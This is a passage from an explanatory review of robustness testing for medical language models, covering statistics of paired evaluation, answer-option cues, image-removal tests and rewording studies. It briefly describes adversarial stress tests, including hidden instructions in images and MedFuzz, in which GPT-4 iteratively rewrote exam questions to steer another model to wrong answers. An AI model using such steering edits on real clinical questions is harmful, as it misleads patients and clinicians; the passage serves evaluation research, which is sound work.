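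In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies, found in a September 2025 search, that deliberately varied the input to medical language models. Two physicians judged whether each study's test resembled something a clinician could plausibly ask in routine work. Eleven did, 19 did not, and three were mixed. Of the 19, 15 relied on deliberate deception, such as instructions hidden in an image. Three used inputs foreign to any clinical process, such as a placeholder where a finding should be, and one swapped the patient's gender.

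Experts from the relevant field took part in 19 of the 33 studies, and only eight of those 19 had a plausible design. Chang and colleagues recorded whether experts helped to design a study or assess the model's output, which is a looser standard than reading each altered item. Experts helped to design 18 of the 19 studies, so they had an opportunity to check the edits, but the review does not report how often clinicians did so.

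A test can be informative even if it is unrealistic. Giving a model the answer options without the question is one of the most direct ways to find cues in the options, although no doctor would face this task in practice. Realism matters more when the aim is to learn whether a failure would recur in a clinic.

Studies still vary widely in how they check their test items. Four physicians examined 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs in *MedEinst* and judged 96.1% valid. If the remaining pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are faulty. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues had no clinician review. Experts reviewed all 467 questions in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and excluded those that remained in dispute.

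### Counting the changes

Suppose that a researcher gives a model 200 items in their original form and again after controlled rephrasing, with these invented results.

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 22 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 16 |

The model answers 172 of the 200 original items correctly (86%) and 162 of the reworded items (81%), a net drop of 5 points. Its paired accuracy, the share of items it gets right in both versions, is 75%. It gets 22 items right only in the original version and 12 only in the reworded version, so its flip rate, the share of items on which its answer changes, is 34/200, or 17%. This assumes that it chose the same wrong option both times on the 16 items it never got right. A switch from one wrong option to another would raise the flip rate without affecting accuracy.

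Paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right, is especially useful when the edit changes the right answer, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions then scores zero. It can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. The 28 models that Hou and colleagues tested averaged 45.1% on individual questions in which a patient detail had changed whether a drug warning applied, but got both versions right in only 20.0% of pairs.

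The next thing to establish is whether the 5-point drop could be chance. The 150 items that the model got right twice and the 16 it got wrong twice contain no information about this, since rewording made no difference to them. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the other 34. If rewording had no overall tendency to help or hurt, each of these would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. With *b* items going from right to wrong and *c* going from wrong to right, the test statistic is

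(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (22 − 12)²/(22 + 12) = 100/34 ≈ 2.9.

A value of 2.9 is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. It corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time if rewording favoured neither direction. The formula is an approximation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the coin-toss probabilities be calculated exactly. This gives a p-value of 0.12, or 0.06 if the researcher decided beforehand to look only for a decline. Either way the result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the rewording may have had no effect or caused a large drop.

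Pairing makes the comparison more precise because items that are easy in one version tend to be easy in the other. The standard error of the drop is 2.9 points with pairing, but would be 3.7 if the researcher treated the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated items. Kübler and colleagues developed their version of the test to compare a model with a copy that costs less to run, but the same arithmetic applies to one model answering two versions of a question.

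McNemar's test measures only the net direction of the changes. If 17 items had changed from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero and accuracy would be unchanged. But the model would still have answered 17% of the questions differently when their medical content was the same, which is a failure of invariance. Flip rates also miss some changes, since a model whose confidence in an answer drops from 95% to 85% has not flipped. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, but not every company discloses them.

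### Changes that happen anyway

A model can give different answers to the same unedited question, often because developers have it choose partly at random among likely next tokens. Turning off this randomness does not make its answers fully repeatable, as Kübler and colleagues explain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. A tiny difference in the total can change which token the model chooses, and all the text after it may then differ.

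The researcher therefore needs a rerun baseline, which is the flip rate between two runs on identical items. If rerunning the 200 original items flips 10% of the answers, only 7 of the 17 percentage points can be attributed to rewording. Treating the two flip rates as independent estimates gives a 95% interval for this difference from just above 0 to about 14 points.

Random flips go in both directions about equally often, so they inflate the flip rate but on average cause no net drop in accuracy. They do cause an apparent drop if the researcher keeps only the items that the model first got right, to see whether correct answers survive. About 10 of the 20 flips in the rerun would go from right to wrong, an apparent loss of 5.8% among the 172 items that the model had right, even though nothing was edited. A score such as the one in *MedEinst*, which starts from correctly diagnosed originals,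 therefore needs a baseline from rerunning unedited items selected in the same way.

Comparing a model's answers to a reworded question with its answers on rerunning the unchanged question can show whether wording matters. It is not enough to show whether one particular detail matters, because any edit to the detail also changes the wording. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a single sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. That difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

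They also reanalysed an earlier study of triage decisions, using two Llama models from Meta. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, the edit changed decisions more than rerunning the model did, but in 12 of those 14 the effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrases of similar size. Size matters because heavier paraphrasing flips more decisions. When the decision was whether a patient could manage at home, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. An imperfect paraphrase can also change the medical content, which raises the baseline and may hide a real effect.

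Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that harmless changes of wording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns did. They studied AI agents, not medical questions, so the ratio may not carry over, but a researcher cannot assume that answers that stay the same on a rerun will also stay the same when the question is reworded.

### How many items a test needs

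The invented study was too small for the drop it found. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs required. If *f* is the share of items that change between right and wrong, and *δ* is the drop that the researcher wants to detect, it becomes

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *δ*²)/*δ*².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With *f* = 0.17 and *δ* = 0.05, the test needs about 526 pairs. With only 200, the chance of detecting a true 5-point drop is about 41%, and the drop would have to be about 8 points for the chance to reach 80%. A study that finds "no significant effect" on 200 items has therefore not shown that a model is robust.

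At the same flip rate, all 1,273 English test questions in MedQA would be enough to detect a drop of about 3 points. If averaging several runs reduced the random flips and brought *f* down to 0.10, about 306 pairs would be enough to detect a 5-point drop.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 53 questions make 530 pairs, but a model that misunderstands one question may fail all ten versions of it. The same problem can arise with hundreds of questions from one template. Kotawala found that allowing for such grouping can change conclusions even on a set of 12,032 questions. Of nine gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking, four were too small to detect reliably when he treated the questions as independent, and six were too small when he allowed for similarities within each subject.

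## Can models answer when the question is removed?

If a model scores well above chance on a partial-input test, something in the part it was shown predicts the right answer. For example, deleting the vignette from the lisinopril case removes the main reason to choose spironolactone, but a model that relies on the option's length or dose would still pick it.

### From sentence pairs to answer options

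The test became common in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined. To build SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and had them write a hypothesis of each kind. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote, as the undetermined hypothesis, that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Captions rarely give motives, so inventing one is an easy way to write an undetermined hypothesis. A program could learn to spot such hypotheses without seeing any captions.

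*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset, while guessing would score about 33% on either. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran this kind of test on ten datasets and recommended including it in reports on new ones, since whether one sentence follows from another should depend on both.

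The same problem appeared in MedNLI, even though physicians wrote its hypotheses. The premises came from the medical histories of intensive-care patients. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that the same classifier scored 61.9. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, got 62.6 with a similar classifier and identified the cues. When physicians needed a false statement, they often denied that the patient had a problem or said the patient was well, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm". Of the pairs that fitted this pattern, 83.8% were false. For an undetermined statement, they often named a common condition or a plausible cause, such as smoking or a drug overdose. For a true statement, they replaced a specific term with a general one, such as clindamycin with "antibiotic".

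Some of these cues have medical content. Patients in intensive care are usually very ill, so a doctor who knew where the notes came from could mark "normal heart rhythm" as probably false without reading the premise. The doctor would have a sensible reason for the correct answer, but would not have made the inference from the patient's history that the item is meant to test.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied the test to language models answering multiple-choice questions. They showed four models 5 to 25 example items with the questions removed, then asked them to answer new items from the options alone. The items came from MMLU, from a set of school science questions called ARC, and from HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did better than always choosing the most common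 answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The 2018 classifier, by contrast, needed a large training set to learn its cues.

The team also checked whether the models had memorized the answer letters. They kept the question but left the options blank, removed them, or replaced all four with the text of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Scores exceeded the baseline only once, and barely. This makes memorized letters an unlikely explanation, but a model that remembered the right answer's text but not its letter would also have scored near the baseline.

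### Questions about an organ that does not exist

When the question is removed from a real medical test item, a model may still do well because it has learned medicine. Griot and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge instead. A physician wrote a short account of the Glianorex, an imaginary organ with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, wrote four-option questions from it and translated them into French. There were 488 questions in total. Fourteen models then took the test without seeing either textbook.

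The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions scored 27% each, about what guessing would give. The models could not have known anything about the Glianorex, but their margin over the physicians may not be due only to test-taking skill, because some of the questions can be answered from general medical sense. In one, a man who works night shifts, takes little exercise, eats processed food and drinks alcohol is admitted to hospital with mood swings and tremors. The correct answer combines a laboratory test with a nutritional supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a more regular body clock and stress management. Two of the distractors propose surgery or a transplant. A reader who has never heard of the organ can match the treatments to the man's habits.

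The physicians said the invented terms made them guess instead of using their expertise, so they may have missed such opportunities. Their score of 27% shows that the questions are hard for doctors who don't know the organ, but it probably understates how well a doctor could do by treating each question as a puzzle.

To measure how much the options alone helped, the team tested DeepSeek-V3 with the question text removed. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on complete items, so the options alone took it nearly half of the way from chance to its full score. The other 23.6 points must have come from connections between the question and the options, whether in wording or in general medical sense, because the model could not have remembered facts about the organ.

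Length does not seem to be the cue, since the options DeepSeek-V3 chose did not differ significantly in length from those it rejected. The right answer to the treatment question above is the longest option, but it is also the most specific, and a model could prefer it for that reason. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes gave specificity as a reason for its choices.

Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation. Griot and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical question sets. But a general ability to draw inferences from unfamiliar text would produce the same correlation.

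### Real exams and a test of hazardous knowledge

Human examiners leave fewer cues, judging by a large set of Iranian exam questions. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,785 four-option questions from 14 years of national residency exams. Given only the options from the 5,236 test questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6%, where chance is 25%. With the questions included, it scored 82.4% in Persian. The 10.6-point lead over chance from the options alone is too large to be luck on so many questions, but it is small compared with the 57-point lead on complete items.

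The model did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%. Options in ethics questions often mention informed consent or patient autonomy, and some distractors propose something clearly unacceptable, such as withholding information from a patient. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues conclude that the model may recognise moral vocabulary rather than reason about ethics. This criticism is fair for options that merely sound formal. But a doctor who rejects an option because it breaches a basic duty to patients is applying ethical knowledge, even without seeing the case.

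Many questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, can be guessed from the answer options alone. The test has 1,273 four-option questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge related to biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to measure what their models still knew after they removed text about such topics from the training data. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

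All three were right on the same 405 items, or 31.8% of the set. If they had guessed blindly and independently, the expected number would be

1,273 × 0.25³ ≈ 20.

Their actual scores make more overlap likely, but if the three models' successes were unrelated, all three would be right on only about 179 items. Their successes cluster on the same items, which suggests that the options of certain items reveal the answer and that the effect is not specific to one model. Two of the three models come from Meta, though, so they may also share tendencies.

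The team removed these 405 items and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. They then compared three versions of a model they had trained from scratch. One was trained on all the text, and the other two on text from which a weaker or a stronger filter had removed documents on the hazardous topics. This time the models saw complete items, including the questions.

| Training text | All 1,273 items | The 405 removed items | The 868 robust items |
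|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model scores almost 10 points lower on the robust items than on the full set. O'Brien and colleagues take the gap between the removed and robust items as confirmation that the original test is full of exploitable patterns. However, the stronger filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the 405 removed items and by only 8.5 on the robust ones. Filtering should have made little difference to the removed items if they needed no specialist biology, so much of the unfiltered model's success on them seems to depend on biological knowledge. The strongly filtered model still scored 49.1% on them, nearly twice the chance level, so cues or general biology must help as well.

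Removing every item that all three models can guess from the options alone also removes many that are easy for anyone who knows the subject. Some cues will remain, because an item stayed in the set if even one model missed it. The totals imply that the three models would score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust items without seeing the question. This is close to chance, but removing the items they all guessed guarantees part of that drop.

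### Image questions without the image

In one of the stress tests in *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions from the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the New England Journal of Medicine questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. These results alone are not evidence of shortcuts, since the text may contain enough information for a diagnosis.

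The team therefore selected 175 of the New England Journal items that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. For example, the text might ask only for the diagnosis. Each item has five options, so chance is 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Without the images, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same as GPT-5, but GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. This counted as failure, although declining is the best response to a question about a missing picture.

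Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors one at a time with options from unrelated items.

| GPT-5's score | Original distractors | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced | All 4 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| With the image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Unrelated distractors made the task easier when the image was included, as one would expect, but brought GPT-5 down to chance when it was removed. Gu and colleagues see this as a brittle dependence on patterns in the test, but no reasoner could beat chance on these altered items if the text and the options contained no clue. The result is more useful as evidence that the original clue was probably in the original options as a group. If GPT-5 had simply favoured diagnoses that are often correct in the journal, or had memorized only the right answer, it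 should have kept some of its advantage when the distractors changed, but it lost all of it. An examiner chooses distractors that resemble the right answer, so a model could pick the option that has most in common with the others. It could also have memorized the full set of options.

Balepur and colleagues found signs of the same thing in general-knowledge questions. Models did worse on ARC and MMLU when asked whether each option was correct on its own than when shown all four together. In medicine, knowing which answers are often right seems to help little by itself. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) tested a program that never reads the question and picks the option that was most often correct in training. It scored about 28%.

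Replacing one distractor with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's score without the image to 42.9%. If the model had picked "Unknown" because the image was missing, its score would have fallen. Gu and colleagues report that the change raised scores across models, but o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

Gu and colleagues' option-order test is less convincing. Without images, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they attribute to a reliance on position. That is a net loss of 10 correct answers out of 175. By McNemar's test, this loss is significant only if no more than 26 answers changed between right and wrong, and the team published neither the number of changes nor a rerun of the baseline. With images, shuffling raised the score by 8 items, which they say may be random variation, and the loss of 10 could be too.

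In the last test of this kind, Gu and colleagues replaced the image instead of removing it. For 40 items, they swapped in an image that fits a distractor, which then became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret the drop as reliance on memorized links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. A model that ignored the image and kept its old answer would score close to zero after the swap, so GPT-5 was following the new image about half of the time.

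They also asked models to reason step by step on about 100 items from two image sets. This lowered the accuracy of every model except the small o4-mini. Some right answers came with descriptions of images the models had never received.

### When the options reveal the question

All of these models beat chance with something essential missing.

| Items | Part withheld | Model | Chance | Without it | Complete item |
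|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glianorex | Question text | DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 46.5% | 70.1% |
| PersianMedQA | Question text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 35.6% | 82.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Question text | Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 54.7% | Not reported |
| New England Journal, image needed | Image | GPT-5 | 20% | 37.7% | 66.3% |

A well-informed reader can sometimes work out the missing question from the answer options, so correct answers without the question don't always come from surface cues, the usual explanation. For example, amlodipine, hydrochlorothiazide, spironolactone and doxazosin all treat high blood pressure, and two of them change potassium levels, in opposite directions. A pharmacologist might use this knowledge of the drugs to guess that the question is about potassium, which would leave two candidates instead of four.

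Balepur and colleagues tested whether models can do this by having each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as when the model chose directly from the options. The team also read a sample of the ARC questions that Meta's LLaMA 2 wrote. In 43 cases, the model picked the right option and its question had an answer among the options. Of those 43 questions, 42% meant the same as the original. None matched the original word for word, which makes exact memorization unlikely.

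Current models can do the same with medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave models the answer options from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US licensing exam. The models had to reconstruct the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%. The judge appears reliable, since it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 mismatched questions in a check with known answers.

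This is enough to produce a high score without any surface cues. Suppose that a model reconstructs 26.8% of the questions, answers all of those correctly and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score from the options alone is

0.268 + 0.732 × 0.25 ≈ 45%.

By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash would need to reconstruct only about 14% of the PersianMedQA questions to score 35.6%. Nobody has measured how many it can reconstruct, so the calculation shows only that scores of this size are weak evidence that a model relies on surface cues.

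A model can reconstruct a missing question from memory as well as by inference, and Nananukul and Kejriwal use reconstruction mainly as a rough sign of contamination. With the options visible, accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on questions the model could reconstruct than on those it could not. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because easier questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, at 55.9% to 71.0% of the total. Memory of whole items is therefore unlikely to account for most correct answers, although a model may have seen a question and still be unable to reconstruct it from four options.

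The study also withheld the options and kept the question. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialised in medicine, Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. However, some exam questions have no single answer without their options. A question that asks which of the following is most likely may have a better answer that the examiner did not list. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 of the 1,273 items in WMDP-Bio for reasons like this when they made a version without visible options. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 of their questions, so their 31-point drop reflects both reliance on the options and the ambiguity of the shortened questions.

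### Cues that models write for each other

Balepur and colleagues found their highest score without the question (58.5%) on HellaSwag, the only one of their three sets in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the distractors. A difference in style could therefore distinguish the right answer from the distractors. Models wrote the entire Glianorex test, so it has no contrast between human and model writing, but the models may still have phrased right answers differently from wrong ones.

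*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) provides some evidence that different models leave similar cues in what they write. In the study, language models wrote the hypotheses for an inference task, and classifiers were trained on those hypotheses alone. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on those written by people. If the same is true of exam questions, a model could find the right Glianorex option because it sounds like a correct answer written by a model, a cue that would not help a physician.

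The Glianorex scores fit this explanation but don't confirm it. GPT-4 Turbo did no better on the English questions it had written itself (65%) than on those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (69%). As with MedEvalArena, questions written by different models could still share cues. To test for them, researchers could have physicians write questions about the same imaginary organ and check whether the models' advantage shrinks.

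### Ignoring the question is possible but not proven

Even when a score comes from surface cues, it shows only that a model could answer without the question. The model might still use the question when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained on inference data full of cues. They took items that had been answered correctly by simpler models or by models given only part of the input, and edited the context so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the context is a premise. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is false. In the edited premise, she is riding it through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

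A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep the old label and get every edited item wrong. RoBERTa got about three-quarters of the 600 edited items right, so it had clearly learned to use the premise too. But it got only 42% right when the edit made an undetermined hypothesis true, so cues in the hypothesis may have misled it on some items.

In the medical tests, too, the models used the questions and images when they had them. DeepSeek-V3 gained 23.6 points when it could read the Glianorex questions, and GPT-5 gained 28.6 when it could see the images. These gains are averages, so a model might still ignore the patient on items it can answer from the options alone. The best check would be to edit the vignettes of those items so that a different option becomes right, as the image swap did with pictures. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* uses a control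 that takes less work, pairing each question with the options from another. If a model still picks the other question's right answer more often than chance, it is working from the options even when it has a question to read.

A score near chance does not prove that an item set is free of cues either, because a cue may appear only when both parts of an item are present. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI, in which several hypotheses describe a crying child. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label, but when the last noun of the premise is "camera", the hypothesis is usually false, presumably because children in such captions are smiling for a photograph. When a simple model was also given that noun, it correctly answered items that it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. A medical item could have the same flaw if the right option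 repeats an unusual word from the vignette, and testing a model on the options alone would not reveal it.

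## Do answers survive rewording that leaves the medicine unchanged?

A model that reads the whole question may still depend on how the examiner phrased it. Rephrasing the question tests for this, and the main difficulty is changing only the wording.

### Making and checking a reworded item

The researcher first lists the clinical facts, including symptoms the patient does not have. A person or a language model then rewrites the text, and a checker compares the new version with the list. If a fact is missing, altered or added, or if a different answer is now best, the researcher has the item rewritten or drops it.

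Here is an invented case in an examiner's prose.

> A 34-year-old man presents with a 2-day history of sharp retrosternal chest pain. The pain worsens on inspiration and in the supine position and eases when he leans forward. He had an upper respiratory infection one week ago. He denies leg swelling. What is the most likely diagnosis?

A patient might put it like this.

> I'm a 34-year-old man, and for two days I've had a stabbing pain behind my breastbone. It gets worse when I breathe in deeply or lie flat, and it eases when I lean forward. I had a cold last week. My legs aren't swollen. What do I most likely have?

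Both versions point to pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, largely because of how the pain changes with position. If the patient had instead said "it's worst at night in bed" and not mentioned leaning forward, he would have sounded just as natural, but acid reflux would also have been a reasonable answer. A model that gave that answer would not have been misled by style.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) checks rewrites with a list of yes/no questions, including whether the rewrite keeps the core claim, adds no facts, and leaves right answers right and wrong answers wrong. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and recorded when each illness began, what set it off, the main symptom, any accompanying symptoms and the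 important negative findings. Rewrites that departed from this record were redone.

Simple automatic checks are less reliable. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used a program that picks synonyms by how similarly words occur in text, and it replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Keyword matching can make the opposite mistake and report a change in meaning where there is little or none. Xia found that models given everyday language tended to answer with "a heavy pressure in the chest" where the record had "retrosternal crushing pain", and a keyword count treated the symptom as lost. Xia regards the two phrases as equivalent, though the everyday one is less exact about where the pain is.

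### MedFuzz and edits that add facts

An early test, *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), required only that the right answer stay the same. It targeted a simplifying assumption of licensing exams, whose writers avoid patient details that invite stereotyped thinking, even though doctors see such details all the time. GPT-4 added details of this kind to MedQA questions to steer another model towards a wrong option. After each failed attempt, it received the other model's reasoning and confidence and tried again, up to five times.

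In one item, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his parents were poor immigrants who used herbal remedies, that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia, and that his family came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited variant, is common. The target model then changed its answer to haemoglobin C. The boy's blood cells still pointed to sickle cell disease. But family history and origin are real evidence about inherited disorders, as Ness and colleagues acknowledge, so the edit changed the case as well as the wording.

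Repeated attempts also make errors by chance more likely. If each rerun had a 5% chance of turning a correct answer wrong, five reruns would turn about 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of correct answers wrong at least once. To check individual cases, the team made 30 control edits with the same sentence structure but harmless details. In the sickle cell case, no control edit affected the model as much as the attack did. In the other cases reported, the p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, so the stereotypes may have mattered no more than any other added detail. Even after five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at about the human average of 76.6%.

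### The same cases in patients' voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tried to change how the patient tells the facts while keeping all of them. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. The clinical voice stays close to an examiner's prose. In the socioeconomic voice, patients describe their illness along with worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, they talk about family and tradition and describe their bodies in metaphors. A separate auditing step listed every fact in the original and checked that the retelling kept it, and the team regenerated any retelling that failed. Three physicians then read the retellings of 100 cases and found no missing or altered facts.

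Twelve freely downloadable models answered all 3,000 retellings. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Model | Accuracy, clinical voice | Loss, socioeconomic voice (points) | Loss, cultural voice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.8% | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 66.7% | 11.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 11.1 | 15.1 |
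| Mistral Small 24B | 75.2% | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.4% | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.5% | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.2% | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 52.2% | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0% | 5.9 | 6.9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), which means 26% more wrong answers. Larger models were more accurate overall but showed no sign of a smaller drop.

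One case describes a shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a form of dementia that changes behaviour and language. A tempting wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. In the clinical retelling, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In the cultural retelling, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom, but metaphor can't be the whole explanation, because just as many chose Lewy body dementia in the socioeconomic retelling, where he says plainly that he isn't seeing things and the full original vignette follows his account.

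### Style or missing facts?

The models may have lost accuracy because the retellings made the facts vaguer or harder to find. The patients' accounts average 261 words in the socioeconomic voice and 301 in the cultural one, compared with 117 in the clinical voice, and only about half give the patient's age as a number. The audit checked for lost facts but did not reject added ones. According to the study's main automatic judge, 86% of the socioeconomic and 79% of the cultural retellings add at least one medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, so a strict checklist would have failed most of them.

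None of these differences explains much of the loss by itself. The loss was about the same for shorter and longer retellings, and it didn't grow with the number of added details. It was 8.5 points on questions where both patient accounts gave the age as a number, and 6.5 points (95% interval 2.6 to 10.5) on the 106 of those that also had at most one relevant addition per retelling.

The best evidence against missing facts as the explanation for lower accuracy comes from 84 socioeconomic retellings in which the generating model accidentally pasted the whole original vignette after the patient's account. Accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice, even though every fact was there in the examiner's own words. The patient's account itself lowered accuracy, though the cause could have been the extra material rather than the style.

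Singh and colleagues do not claim that voice alone caused the loss. They generated the patient voices with a higher randomness setting than the clinical one and narrated them in the first person instead of the third. They also didn't have doctors answer the retold questions, and a doctor might well do worse with 300 words of metaphor than with 117 words of clinical prose.

### Attempts to restore accuracy

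The team then tried several remedies. The results below are averages for 11 models, excluding OpenBioLLM, which could not reliably do the steps that involve restating the case.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step and ignore style | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
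| Extract the facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in every voice but did not significantly narrow the gap for any model. Telling models to ignore style narrowed it slightly, but only because they did worse on the clinical voice. Extracting the facts halved the gap but lowered accuracy everywhere. The most useful method was to have the model rewrite the patient's account as an ordinary vignette and answer from that. This also halved the gap, and it raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points, though part of this gain came from also giving the model the exam's original question sentence at the second step.

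Prose worked better than the form, probably because it kept more of the case. A judge model estimated that the prose rewrites preserved 96% of the facts in the clinical retellings, 84% in the socioeconomic ones and 81% in the cultural ones, compared with 80%, 73% and 72% for the forms. In the sample the team audited, the remaining difference between voices after rewriting disappeared once the analysis accounted for lost facts. So lost facts do seem to matter, but the patient's account included them and the model dropped them when restating it.

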